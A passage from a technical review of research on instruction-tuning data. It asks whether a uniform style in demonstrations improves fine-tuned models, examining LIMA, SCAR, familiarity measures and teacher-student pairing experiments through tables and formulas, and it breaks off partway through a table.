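| Filtered Stack Exchange in growing amounts | No gain from up to 16 times as much data | Quantity |

The researchers removed the quality and style filters together, so the half-point gain in the first comparison, which looks like the best evidence for uniform style, may come entirely from better content. The filtered set contained only top answers with a score of at least 10 from Stack Exchange users. The length filter made the set more uniform, but it also removed every short answer, and a model trained on what remained would tend to write longer answers. The grading scale favoured this by requiring detail for a 4 and headings, bullet points or numbered lists for a 6. A fairer test would keep the vote threshold in both sets, match their average length, and vary only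 the spread of styles.

The second comparison, if it bears on uniformity at all, is evidence against it. wikiHow articles follow one publication's format, while the Stack Exchange answers came from volunteers in 174 communities, so the wikiHow set was probably more uniform in form. It produced the worse model. But all its prompts were "how to" questions, which could easily explain why the model did badly on other kinds. Zhou and colleagues presented the experiment as a test of prompt variety and acknowledged that other differences between the sources might have affected the result.

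In the quantity experiment, every dataset came from the same source and passed the same filters, so uniformity of style should have stayed about the same throughout. The practical lesson is that if more demonstrations of the same kind add little, a team can spend more time on the style or substance of each one.

The paper's results are also a reason not to judge demonstrations by loss alone. During training, LIMA's perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers rose, which is normally a bad sign, while the graded quality of its own answers improved. The researchers therefore chose among saved versions of the model by reading their answers to 50 development prompts.

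### Adding formats that were missing

Two further experiments found large effects from a few demonstrations. Both added a form of response that the dataset had lacked.

The original 1,000 demonstrations contained no conversations with more than one turn. In ten test conversations, LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns, and the researchers rated 45.2 percent of its responses excellent. They then wrote 10 dialogues, adapted 20 more from Stack Exchange comments, and retrained the model with these 30 added. Failures fell to 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose to 76.1 percent.

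In the other experiment, the researchers added six demonstrations with specified structures, such as a product page with three named sections. They report examples of the difference but no scores. Asked for a marketing plan with five named elements, LIMA without the six demonstrations wrote an executive summary and a list of what such a plan would contain. With them, it wrote the plan under the five headings, although none of the demonstrations was a marketing plan.

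Six demonstrations are about 0.6 percent of the dataset. LIMA could probably learn from so few because the prompts specified the structure, and a response should nearly always include named sections when the prompt requests them. Both additions made the dataset more varied in form, and the model improved. A house style that banned headings or lists would have prevented the second improvement.

### Later tests of the hypothesis

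Later researchers have mostly confirmed that models learn form quickly, while disagreeing about how much else they learn after pretraining. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and others on 1,000 demonstrations from a single task. They tested the models on that task, then had GPT-4o choose between their answers:

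| Task | Accuracy, LIMA data (%) | Accuracy, task data (%) | GPT-4o preferred LIMA data (%) | GPT-4o preferred task data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | 14.7 | 46.5 | 84.4 | 0.24 |
| Questions needing several steps (SubQA) | 21 | 36 | 20 | 57 |

On maths, GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the model that was wrong far more often. This weakens the case for LIMA, because its main results were preferences and helpfulness grades. The accuracy gap is not evidence for or against uniformity, because the task data differed from LIMA's in content as well as form.

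Raghavendra and colleagues also trained models on 100 demonstrations, 1,000 demonstrations and each full training set, then used GPT-4o to classify the errors in the models' wrong answers. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 demonstrations, while reasoning errors kept falling. All the demonstrations for a task used the same layout, a chain of subquestions followed by the final answer. About 100 uniform demonstrations are therefore enough to teach a simple layout, but the experiment did not test how many more would be needed if the layouts were mixed.

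Chen and colleagues also found little improvement in maths when they trained Llama 2 models on LIMA's data. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K rose only from 3.7 to 5.8 percent. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, its harm score rose from 3.84 to 4.63, while Llama 2's chat model scored 1.00. LIMA's data contains 13 demonstrations for harmful or toxic prompts. Chen and colleagues could match the chat model's score by changing only the output layer, so the model probably already had the capacity to refuse, and LIMA's data had too few examples to bring it out.

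In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert argues that LIMA had some of the right intuitions for the wrong reasons. He accepts that a few thousand demonstrations can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat tests, but says these gains do not always carry over to harder capabilities. He has the same reservation about *LIMO* (2025), which extends the "less is more" argument from alignment to complex reasoning.

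Part of this dispute comes from the hypothesis being vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made it precise by measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

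A task's complexity given a model is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score with access to the model. The program can contain a prompt, compressed demonstrations or changes to the weights. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many otherwise complex tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the pretrained Olmo3 32B to 72.2 percent on GSM8K. Without such programs, none of the three pretrained models they tested scored above 29.6 percent. A program of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4 percent, and larger ones did not improve on that substantially. Raghavendra and colleagues had taken LIMA's hypothesis to mean that performance should stop improving after a few demonstrations. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a short program can be enough to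 do a task well even if doing it perfectly takes a long one, so a claim about how little adaptation a task needs must specify the target score. They varied the length and type of the programs but not the uniformity of the demonstrations, so their results support the premise that adaptation can require little information but don't test whether a single style reduces the amount required.

The later experiment most relevant to house styles is in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024), which trained Llama 3.1 8B on LIMA's responses without the prompts. Human evaluators still rated 82 percent of the model's answers excellent, compared with 91 percent after ordinary SFT on the same data. They rated 95 percent of the untuned model's answers unacceptable. Even training on 1,000 passages from news articles, which GPT-4o had edited for readability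 and tone, produced a model that gave appropriate answers, in the concise style of the passages.

When evaluators compared the two LIMA-trained models, they called 82 percent of the pairs ties, preferred the ordinary SFT model in 13 percent and preferred the model trained on responses alone in 5 percent. An and colleagues read the cases across their experiments where ordinary SFT had won, and found that its answers often had a format better suited to the prompt. Demonstrations evidently teach a model which form fits which request, as well as what forms exist. They could not teach which form fits which request if a house style gave every answer the same form.

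## Experiments that vary style consistency directly

SCAR, which Li and colleagues first posted in 2024 and published at ACL in July 2025, addresses the question most directly. They trained models on several versions of the same answers, and the more uniform versions usually produced better models. But those versions also differed from the human originals in author, length and familiarity, and on the largest set of coding questions the gains didn't track uniformity.

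### Three versions of each answer

Li and colleagues started with human answers to 10,000 coding questions from Stack Exchange and to LIMA's 1,000 prompts. A chat model then wrote two more answers to each prompt. For the "referenced" answer, it received the human answer and instructions to keep that answer's meaning but write as if it had never seen it. It wrote the "direct" answer from the prompt alone.

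This design is meant to separate form from approach. Referenced answers keep the human's approach but use the chat model's wording, so if training on them produces a better model than training on the human answers, form may be the reason. Direct answers have similar wording but follow the chat model's approach, so a further gain may come from approach. The filter kept only prompts whose human answers and rewrites were close in perplexity, which left 944 coding prompts and 407 from LIMA.

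The three teachers, from strongest to weakest, were the chat models GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 70B Chat and Llama 2 13B Chat. Each set of prompts had seven datasets, counting the human answers.

The students were CodeLlama 7B for code and Llama 3 8B for the LIMA prompts. The coding tests covered four programming languages, and the main score was pass@1, the share of problems solved in one attempt. For open questions, Llama 3 70B Chat graded the student's answers to 2,500 prompts against those of a GPT-4 model. The researchers reported a length-controlled win rate, the share of comparisons the student won after a correction for graders' preference for longer answers. The win rates are all low because GPT-4 was much stronger than the student.

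### The main results

"Spread" in these tables means standard deviation, and the helpfulness and correctness ratings are GPT-4's. The results on the LIMA prompts were:

| Demonstrations | Spread of type-token ratio | Spread of perplexity | Mean perplexity | Helpfulness / correctness | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 20.49 | 1.53 | 4.42 | 3.86 / 4.14 | 1.93 |
| GPT-3.5, referenced | 18.43 | 1.52 | 4.02 | 3.79 / 4.00 | 3.64 |
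| GPT-3.5, direct | 16.06 | 0.64 | 2.51 | 3.91 / 4.16 | 5.67 |
| Llama 2 70B, referenced | 16.51 | 1.45 | 3.51 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 3.96 |
| Llama 2 70B, direct | 15.63 | 0.42 | 2.09 | 3.85 / 4.22 | 6.25 |
| Llama 2 13B, referenced | 13.64 | 1.19 | 3.10 | 3.75 / 3.89 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2 13B, direct | 14.22 | 0.38 | 2.06 | 3.29 / 3.48 | 6.22 |

Rewriting the human answers roughly doubled the win rate with every teacher, and having the teacher answer from scratch raised it further. The gain from 1.93 to 3.64 is more than three times the standard error from sampling 2,500 test prompts, which is about half a point. The differences among the three direct datasets could be due to chance.

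On code, the results were:

| Demonstrations | Spread of type-token ratio | Spread of perplexity | Mean perplexity | Helpfulness / correctness | Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 24.23 | 0.33 | 1.85 | 3.29 / 3.70 | 26.56 |
| GPT-3.5, referenced | 8.16 | 0.33 | 1.84 | 3.44 / 3.70 | 29.82 |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 8.14 | 0.30 | 1.78 | 3.32 / 3.45 | 31.00 |
| Llama 2 70B, referenced | 11.90 | 0.36 | 1.81 | 3.14 / 3.54 | 29.82 |
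| Llama 2 70B, direct | 13.52 | 0.28 | 1.57 | 3.18 / 2.71 | 30.89 |
| Llama 2 13B, referenced | 7.46 | 0.27 | 1.76 | 2.65 / 2.68 | 26.61 |
| Llama 2 13B, direct | 8.86 | 0.28 | 1.76 | 1.85 / 1.70 | 26.42 |

The first comparison looks like good evidence that uniform form helps. GPT-3.5's rewrites had the same spread of perplexity as the human answers, almost the same average perplexity and similar quality, but only a third of the spread in type-token ratio. Fine-tuning on the rewrites improved pass@1 by 3.26 points.

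Llama 2 13B's answers were also much more uniform than the human ones, but they didn't improve performance on code. Li and colleagues conclude that consistency can't make up for much lower quality. On the LIMA prompts, however, the same teacher's direct answers got a win rate of 6.22 percent, about three times that of the human answers, even though GPT-4 rated them less helpful and less correct. The quality gap was smaller on these prompts. The tests also differ, since a program with a bug fails, while a grader may still prefer an answer with a mistake.

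Without the human answers, consistency of form no longer predicts the coding results. Llama 2 70B's direct answers had the widest spread in type-token ratio of the six model-written datasets, yet they did about as well as GPT-3.5's. Llama 2 13B's rewrites had the narrowest spread and did about as badly as the human answers. Helpfulness predicts the results better. The four datasets rated above 3 scored between 29.8 and 31.0, and the two rated below 3 scored under 27.

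On the LIMA prompts, the win rate correlates with the spread of perplexity, but also with its mean. Ranking all seven datasets by spread gives the same order as ranking them by mean, so the experiment can't separate the effect of uniformity from that of familiarity. Familiarity is a serious alternative explanation, since *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) reports drops of 12 to 14 percent on code when a stronger teacher, instead of the student, wrote the final answers.

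### Why LIMA's answers look inconsistent

LIMA's human answers were the least uniform of the seven datasets on six of the seven measures, although they are known for their uniform style. For example, their average sentence length had a spread of 49.2 words, compared with 21.4 for GPT-3.5's rewrites. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that people find it hard to write consistently.

That is a little unfair to LIMA, which aimed for a uniform tone in only 200 of its demonstrations. Much of the measured variation probably also reflects length, which affects the type-token ratio and apparently the punctuation count. The human answers were the second most uniform of the seven on the vocabulary measure that depends least on length, with a spread of 4.38 compared with 6.04 for GPT-3.5's rewrites.

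Even so, if human answers reputed to be consistent can be the least consistent set in a study, a project manager should measure how uniform a dataset is before crediting that uniformity for any result.

### What else changed in the rewrites

The rewrites changed the content of the answers as well as their wording. The human answer about FIFA and instant replay is about 300 words long, and GPT-3.5's rewrite is just over 100. The rewrite drops the second half, in which the writer explains that FIFA had begun to accept the idea and had approved goal-line technology. Such shortening seems to have been common, since the average punctuation count on the LIMA prompts fell from 64.5 in the human answers to 14.3 in GPT-3.5's rewrites. A student model trained on the rewrites was therefore trained on answers that were shorter and contained less information, as well as being more uniform.

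Li and colleagues cite a leaderboard score of 29.98 percent on Python problems for CodeLlama 7B before fine-tuning. The model scored 23.45 percent after training on the 944 human answers, 28.58 percent after training on GPT-3.5's rewrites, and 33.00 percent after training on GPT-3.5's direct answers. So the human answers seem to have made the model worse, and the rewrites mostly avoided this. The researchers attribute the low score to the small dataset.

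They also trained models on all 10,000 coding questions, without removing any prompts. Pass@10 here is the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts:

| Demonstrations | Spread of type-token ratio | Spread of perplexity | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 22.27 | 1.41 | 31.65 | 46.63 |
| GPT-3.5, referenced | 7.95 | 0.31 | 31.66 | 48.82 |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 7.75 | 0.28 | 35.11 | 49.68 |
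| Llama 2 70B, referenced | 11.09 | 0.48 | 30.16 | 46.44 |
| Llama 2 70B, direct | 12.49 | 0.25 | 33.11 | 47.35 |

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that uniformity drives the gains. Replacing human answers with GPT-3.5's rewrites made the dataset far more uniform in both form and perplexity, but raised pass@1 by only 0.01 points. Pass@1 rose by another 3.45 points when direct answers replaced the rewrites, although uniformity barely changed on either measure. Quality ratings don't explain the second gain, as they were slightly lower for the direct answers. Pass@10 fits the claim better, because GPT-3.5's rewrites raised it by 2.19 points, but Llama 2 70B's rewrites improved neither score.

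The original pattern held on all 1,000 LIMA prompts, with win rates of 2.29 percent for human answers, 4.07 percent for GPT-3.5's rewrites and 7.15 percent for its direct answers. The evidence for uniformity is therefore stronger on open questions than on code, but mean perplexity also differed most between the versions on open questions.

### A ranker trained on the three versions

Li and colleagues used their findings to build a tool for choosing demonstrations, which is what the name SCAR (Style Consistency-Aware Response Ranking) refers to. It is a small neural network that reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a score $R(x,y)$. They trained it to score direct answers above referenced ones, and referenced ones above human ones:

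$$\mathcal{L}_r = \sum_{(a,b)} \max\big(0,\; \alpha - R(x,y^a) + R(x,y^b)\big)$$

The sum covers three pairs: direct and referenced, referenced and human, and direct and human. In each pair, $y^a$ is the answer that should score higher, by at least the margin $\alpha$. Suppose the margin is 1 and the network scores the direct answer 2.0, the referenced answer 1.4 and the human answer 0.1. The direct answer leads the referenced one by 0.6, so that pair adds 0.4 to the loss. The leads in the other two pairs exceed 1, so those pairs add nothing.

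A pair counts only if both of its answers pass a quality threshold:

$$\min\big(f(x,y^a),\, f(x,y^b)\big) > \sigma$$

Here $f$ is the average of the helpfulness and correctness ratings that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the answer. Without this condition, the network could learn to reward wrong answers that have the right style.

A second loss, with a small weight, helps the network represent form and approach separately. It trains the network to represent referenced answers as similar to direct ones in form and to human ones in approach. The trained ranker put all three versions in the intended order 98.2 percent of the time on new coding examples and 64.8 percent of the time on open questions.

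The researchers score every demonstration in a new pool and keep the top share, such as the top 10 percent. The selected sets are more uniform. For a pool of 10,000 model-written answers to open questions, the spread in type-token ratio fell from 30.0 in the whole pool to 14.8 in the top 10 percent. For human-written answers, it fell from 31.0 to 23.7.

The ranker doesn't measure uniformity, though, because it scores one response at a time. It has learned to score how closely a response resembles the direct answers of a particular chat model, usually GPT-3.5 Turbo. Choosing high-scoring responses makes them resemble each other, but responses written in a strict house style unlike GPT-3.5's could all score low. Any benefit from SCAR's selections could therefore come from the particular style it selects for rather than from uniformity.

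### Training on the selected subsets

For open questions, the human-written pool came from Dolly, a collection of human demonstrations. The model-written pool combined GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers from four sources, including direct and referenced answers to Dolly prompts. Llama 3 8B was the student. These are the win rates for sets of 1,000 chosen from each pool of 10,000:

| How the 1,000 were chosen | Human-written pool (%) | Model-written pool (%) |
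|---|---|---|
| SCAR | 2.67 | 6.61 |
| Longest responses | 1.27 | 6.61 |
| Lowest perplexity | 2.51 | 4.54 |
| Highest quality rating from GPT-3.5 | 1.96 | 4.78 |
| At random | 2.13 | 2.38 |
| No selection (all 10,000) | 2.34 | 3.64 |

In the human-written pool, which is the relevant one for a writing project, training on SCAR's selection scored 0.33 points higher than training on the whole pool, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the responses with the lowest perplexity did almost as well as SCAR.

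SCAR's advantage on the model-written pool is large, but choosing the longest responses matched it. Li and colleagues argue that this fits their theory, because length is a strong marker of style and one of the four sources consistently had longer responses. However, the result fits a theory about length equally well. A fairer test would have compared SCAR's selection with one that had the same average length but a more varied style.

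The main result uses Tülu 2, a mixture of public datasets with about 320,000 demonstrations. OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had a win rate of 3.86 percent after training on the whole mixture, compared with 5.37 percent on SCAR's top 10,000 demonstrations, 5.64 percent on its top 5,000, and 4.08 percent on its top 2,500. StarCoder 15.5B, a coding model, also scored higher with fewer examples, averaging 40.14 on pass@1 and pass@10 with 2,500 selected examples and 37.85 with all 13,000.

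Neither result isolates the effect of style. The scores for the full datasets come from models that other teams had trained and released, so the training procedure may have differed as well as the data. The researchers also don't report results for a random subset of the same size for either model, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain on OLMo came from choosing consistent responses and how much from leaving out most of a messy mixture.

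With the OLMo subset of 5,000 selected demonstrations, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 38.6 to 26.3 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions, hardly changed (39.4 and 39.1 percent). The researchers graded MMLU by matching the text of the model's answer, but graded ARC-Challenge by checking which option the model assigned the highest probability. The model may therefore have kept its knowledge but stopped answering in the form that MMLU's grading required. If so, selecting demonstrations for one style removed a form of answer that some prompts needed.

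### Removing the quality threshold

An ablation removed the ranker's quality threshold. This made little difference when GPT-3.5 Turbo had written the ranker's training examples, presumably because few of its answers were bad. When Llama 2 13B had written them, the ranker without the threshold began to choose consistent but faulty answers from the human coding data.

After training on the top eighth of that data, CodeLlama 7B averaged 29.2 percent pass@1 across the four languages with the threshold and 28.0 percent without it. Training on a random eighth gave 28.1 percent. Selecting for style without regard to quality was therefore no better than choosing at random. The threshold didn't help when the pool consisted of GPT-3.5's answers, which included less bad data to avoid.

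These differences are close to the limit of what the experiment can detect. Li and colleagues report two sets of scores for what appears to be the same configuration of the ranker on the same data. The four-language averages differ by up to 0.4 points between the two sets, and the Python scores by up to 1.4.

### When one model wrote the whole pool

If SCAR works by making data more uniform, it should help less when the data is uniform already. Li and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3.5 Turbo write direct answers to 20,000 coding questions, then selecting from those. They describe the differences between selection methods as typically within 1 to 3 points, and call SCAR's improvements marginal. Averaging pass@1 over the four languages gives these leads for SCAR over a random selection of the same size:

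| Pool of 20,000 coding demonstrations | Top half | Top quarter | Top eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5, four sources mixed | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| GPT-3.5, direct answers only | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

The lead is smaller on average for the uniform pool, as the theory predicts. But it would also be smaller there if the ranker selected for resemblance to GPT-3.5's direct answers, because that pool contains nothing else. The result therefore doesn't favour uniformity over that explanation. The leads are modest in all three pools.

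A more useful comparison, which the paper doesn't make, is between the two full GPT-3.5 pools. They had the same teacher, size and student. One contained only direct answers to Stack Exchange questions. The other was an even mixture of direct answers, referenced answers and two kinds of synthetic exercise, and its spread in type-token ratio was 14.5, against about 8 for GPT-3.5's direct answers to Stack Exchange questions. If uniform style improves a model, training on the first pool should have given higher scores. The average pass@1 was 35.8 percent after training on the full first pool and 35.7 percent after training on the full mixture. The pass@10 scores were also nearly equal, at 49.9 and 49.7.

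Half of the mixture's prompts came from other sources, so more varied prompts may have offset any loss from less uniform answers. The comparison also covers only code, but unlike the rewriting experiment, it changes uniformity while holding the type of author fixed.

### What a stricter test would hold fixed

In the rewriting experiment, every comparison that changes uniformity also changes the type of author or how familiar the answers are to the student. Human answers differ from rewrites in author, length and completeness, while direct answers differ from rewrites in how predictable they are to the student. A convincing test would need a uniform and a varied dataset from equally capable writers, with the same content, average length and mean perplexity.

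Some of this would have been easy to do with the existing data. With the LIMA prompts, students trained on the three teachers' direct answers had win rates of 5.67, 6.25 and 6.22 percent. A student trained on a third of each teacher's answers should get about 6.05 percent if mixing the styles does no harm. The answers would keep their usual quality and familiarity, so a much lower score would be good evidence that the mixing caused the drop.

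Two later studies address related questions but do not repeat the rewriting experiment. *From Macro to Micro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a different group, found that more varied responses produced better models. A single model, Nvidia's tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, wrote new responses to 117,000 prompts, which kept quality fairly even. The researchers then built equal-sized datasets with different numbers of distinct tokens in the responses and trained Llama 2 7B on each. They controlled only tokens that occurred between 10 and 500 times in the data, because more common tokens carry little meaning and rarer ones are often names or typos.

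The score was based on comparisons with a student trained on 10,000 random examples, where 50 means a tie. According to the trend lines, moving from the least to the most varied responses raised the score by about 5 points with 10,000 demonstrations and about 10 with 30,000. Varying the tokens in the prompts rather than the responses lowered the score.

This result is compatible with SCAR's finding, although the two look like opposites. Tokens of middling frequency mostly reflect the subject of a response, and one model wrote every response, so the form probably stayed fairly uniform while the topics varied. The experiment therefore supports varied content but does not test whether a second writing style would have helped or hurt. Responses with many different words may also have been longer, and the model that wrote the demonstrations also did the grading.

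Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) varied style more directly in *PersonaFactory*. They took existing conversations and had models rewrite the users' messages in the voices of invented people, some terse and some formal, without changing the requests. Other model calls, given a description of the person, then wrote new replies. The description doesn't appear in the training data, so the model being trained has to infer the right style from the user's message.

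Students trained on these conversations did about as well on capability tests as students trained on the original data. On prompts from real users, graders preferred the first group's answers at equal length, and those answers adapted more closely to the user's style. Since the users' messages changed along with the replies, this comparison can't show that varied replies caused the improvement. But the replies were written to suit many kinds of user, and the students showed no sign of the capability loss one would expect if a model needed every demonstration to sound the same.

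## Other explanations: familiarity, length and the grader's taste

The SCAR experiments left open why models trained on one chat model's answers did better than models trained on answers from many people. Familiarity is the best-supported explanation. Several studies find that a model learns more from text close to what it would already write, including in cases that uniformity can't explain. Length and graders' preference for certain layouts and tones probably account for some of the gains on chat tests, but they can't explain gains on code that a program runs and checks. These explanations leave less for uniformity to explain but don't rule it out.

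### How familiarity could help

Training pushes a token's probability $p$ up in proportion to $1-p$, so tokens the model already expected change very little. Suppose a response has 400 tokens, of which 40 carry the solution and 360 are connecting prose. If the model gave each solution token a probability of 0.3, those tokens contribute a total push of 40 × 0.7 = 28. Familiar prose, at a probability of 0.95 per token, adds 360 × 0.05 = 18, so the solution accounts for 61 percent of the total. Unfamiliar prose, at 0.6 per token, adds 144, which reduces the solution's share to 16 percent. This estimate is rough because pushes from different tokens can cancel or reinforce each other, but it shows how most of the push can go to wording. Larger changes to the model also put its other abilities at more risk.

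Uniformity could help indirectly. A model trained on a single unfamiliar style soon learns to predict it, and the style then has less effect on the weight updates. Learning 20 unfamiliar styles should take longer. Raghavendra and colleagues found that formatting errors levelled off after about 100 demonstrations in one simple layout, so the delay may not matter much in a large dataset. If this explanation is right, uniformity should help most when there are few demonstrations in a style the model doesn't know, and hardly at all when writers use several styles it knows well.

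### Answers from models and answers from people

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, took five datasets with human-written solutions and had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write new ones. They then fine-tuned two chat models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, on up to 1,000 solutions from each source. Both students found the model-written solutions less surprising, with lower average perplexity. These are their scores, in percent, after training on the human solutions and on GPT-4's:

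| Test | Mistral, human | Mistral, GPT-4 | Llama 2, human | Llama 2, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 43.4 | 59.7 | 36.4 | 42.8 |
| MATH (algebra only) | 20.6 | 30.2 | 12.6 | 15.0 |
| ECQA (common sense) | 68.0 | 72.2 | 63.1 | 65.6 |
| HumanEval (code) | 32.3 | 36.6 | 14.6 | 15.9 |
| MBPP (code) | 27.6 | 35.4 | 20.0 | 20.2 |

Training on GPT-4's solutions worked better than training on human solutions in all ten comparisons, though the difference was very small for Llama 2 on code. Training on human solutions also harmed other skills more. Mistral scored 41.3 percent on GSM8K before any fine-tuning and 25.8 percent after training on human explanations of common-sense questions, but 46.2 percent when trained instead on GPT-4's explanations of the same questions.

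GPT-4 may have explained its solutions better. To test this, the researchers had each teacher paraphrase its own answers, then sorted the versions into a low-perplexity set and a high-perplexity set with the same meaning. Students trained on the low-perplexity set did better in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 7.4 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on algebra and about 2 on common sense.

This is the most direct evidence that wording alone matters, but the paraphrasing may have changed more than familiarity. For Claude, all six scores for the low-perplexity sets are identical to the scores for its original answers, so those sets may have been the originals and the high-perplexity sets their paraphrases. A model told to reword a good answer may make it clumsier or less clear as well as less familiar. The paraphrases may also have been less uniform, but the researchers don't report how much perplexity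 varied within each set.

In another experiment, Mistral rewrote the human solutions in its own style, using two of its own correct answers as examples and no help from a stronger model. It scored 51.0 percent on GSM8K after training on the rewrites, compared with 43.4 percent after training on the human solutions. However, the researchers had to drop the 26 percent of rewrites with wrong final answers, which may have changed the mix of questions. On algebra, only 24 percent of the rewrites were kept. Training on these gave a score of 19.6 percent, compared with 17.4 percent for the human solutions to the same problems, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

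More familiarity is not always better, though. The researchers also had GPT-4 correct Mistral's own attempts while changing as little as possible. These corrected attempts had an average perplexity of 2.47, compared with 3.81 for GPT-4's own answers, yet Mistral averaged 46.8 percent over the five tests after training on either. The corrected attempts were shorter and probably explained less, so their greater familiarity may have made up for that. Familiarity may also stop helping beyond a certain point.

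### A better measure of familiarity

Plain perplexity can be low for a response that the model would rarely write. Step-by-step answers are an example, because they repeat themselves and each step makes the next one easy to predict. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, therefore define familiarity as the average similarity between a candidate response $\hat y$ and the responses $y$ that the model $M$ itself would produce:

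$$F(\hat y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim M}\,[\,s(y, \hat y)\,]$$

Here $s$ measures similarity of meaning. Calculating this average directly would take a lot of computation, so the researchers approximate it with "self-aligned perplexity". They first have the student answer a question in its own way. They then put that answer into the prompt as an example of style and measure the perplexity of a candidate response to a different question. The perplexity is higher when the candidate's style differs from the student's.

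On GSM8K, for example, Mistral scored 62.7 percent after training on step-by-step answers and 59.2 percent after training on Claude's ordinary answers. Claude's answers had the lower plain perplexity (1.96 against 2.09), so choosing by that measure would have meant using the worse training data. The step-by-step answers had the lower self-aligned perplexity (2.26 against 2.45). The researchers chose this case to illustrate the advantage of self-aligned perplexity. Across all their tasks, using it on 50 sample responses to choose how to generate the data gave an average accuracy of 64.19 percent. The candidate methods averaged 62.97 percent, and always using the best single one would have given about 63.5 percent.

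These gains are modest. The method relies on the observation that each way of generating answers has a consistent style, so a few samples can represent the whole dataset. All the candidate datasets were therefore fairly uniform, yet some produced much better students than others. On a test of using software tools, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 45.7 percent with one dataset and 33.9 percent with another. A consistent style evidently doesn't guarantee a good result, and the choice of style matters.

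### The fit between teacher and student

If familiarity matters, the best teacher should depend on the student. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, tested this with 11 teachers and five pretrained students. Each teacher wrote long solutions to 5,000 maths problems, and each student trained on each teacher's set separately, which makes 55 pairings. The researchers repeated everything three times and averaged the results. This table gives accuracy on four maths tests, in percent, for six of the teachers and three of the students:

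| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen 3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 22.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 34.2 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 18.2 |
| Magistral Small | 71.0 | 68.8 | 22.8 | 30.6 |

A teacher's own test score was a poor predictor of how well it taught. GPT-OSS-120B beat Magistral Small by 17 points on the tests but was the worse teacher for all five students. The ranking of teachers also depended on the student. DeepSeek-R1 ranked second of the 11 teachers for Llama 3.1 8B but seventh for Qwen 2.5 3B.

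Uniformity of form can't explain that change in ranking, because a dataset's layout and vocabulary vary by the same amount whichever student trains on it. Uniformity could help explain why some teachers, such as Phi-4, were bad for every student, but so could many other properties of their solutions.

Plain perplexity didn't explain the results well either. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the solutions from Magistral Small were more familiar than those from Qwen 3 8B (a perplexity of about 1.7 against 1.9) but gave a worse student, at 47.6 percent against 52.0. Very unfamiliar solutions did worst. Those from GPT-OSS-20B had a perplexity of about 3.9 and gave 42.7 percent. Yang and colleagues conclude that good demonstrations contain something new in a form the student can absorb, and they propose a ratio to capture this:

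$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \text{rank}(y_k)}{\sum_k -\log p(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The rank of a token is its place in the student's list of candidates, where 1 is the most likely. Suppose two tokens each had probability 0.01, which is a surprisal of 4.6. If one was the fifth most likely candidate and the other the fiftieth, their ratios of rank to surprisal are 1.1 and 10.9. The first token is closer to what the student would have produced itself. A low ratio across a response is good. Over the five students, this ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with how well the datasets trained them.

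*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* builds demonstrations that combine a teacher's reasoning with a student's manner of writing. Its method, TESSY, has the two models take turns within each response. The student writes connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see", and the teacher writes the parts that solve the problem. Two small classifiers detect where each kind of text ends, and TESSY discards anything a model has written past that point. The student also writes the final answer.

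The main experiment used 80,000 programming questions, with GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher and Qwen3-8B as the student. Qwen3-8B had already had extensive training in reasoning. These are the percentages of problems it solved in one attempt on four sets of programming problems:

| Demonstrations | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | LiveCodeBench Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 55.1 | 49.6 | 25.4 | 18.8 |
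| Student's best answer of five | 54.6 | 48.0 | 26.1 | 18.3 |
| Teacher's answers | 41.3 | 36.6 | 22.1 | 8.7 |
| TESSY | 62.9 | 55.4 | 36.7 | 25.4 |

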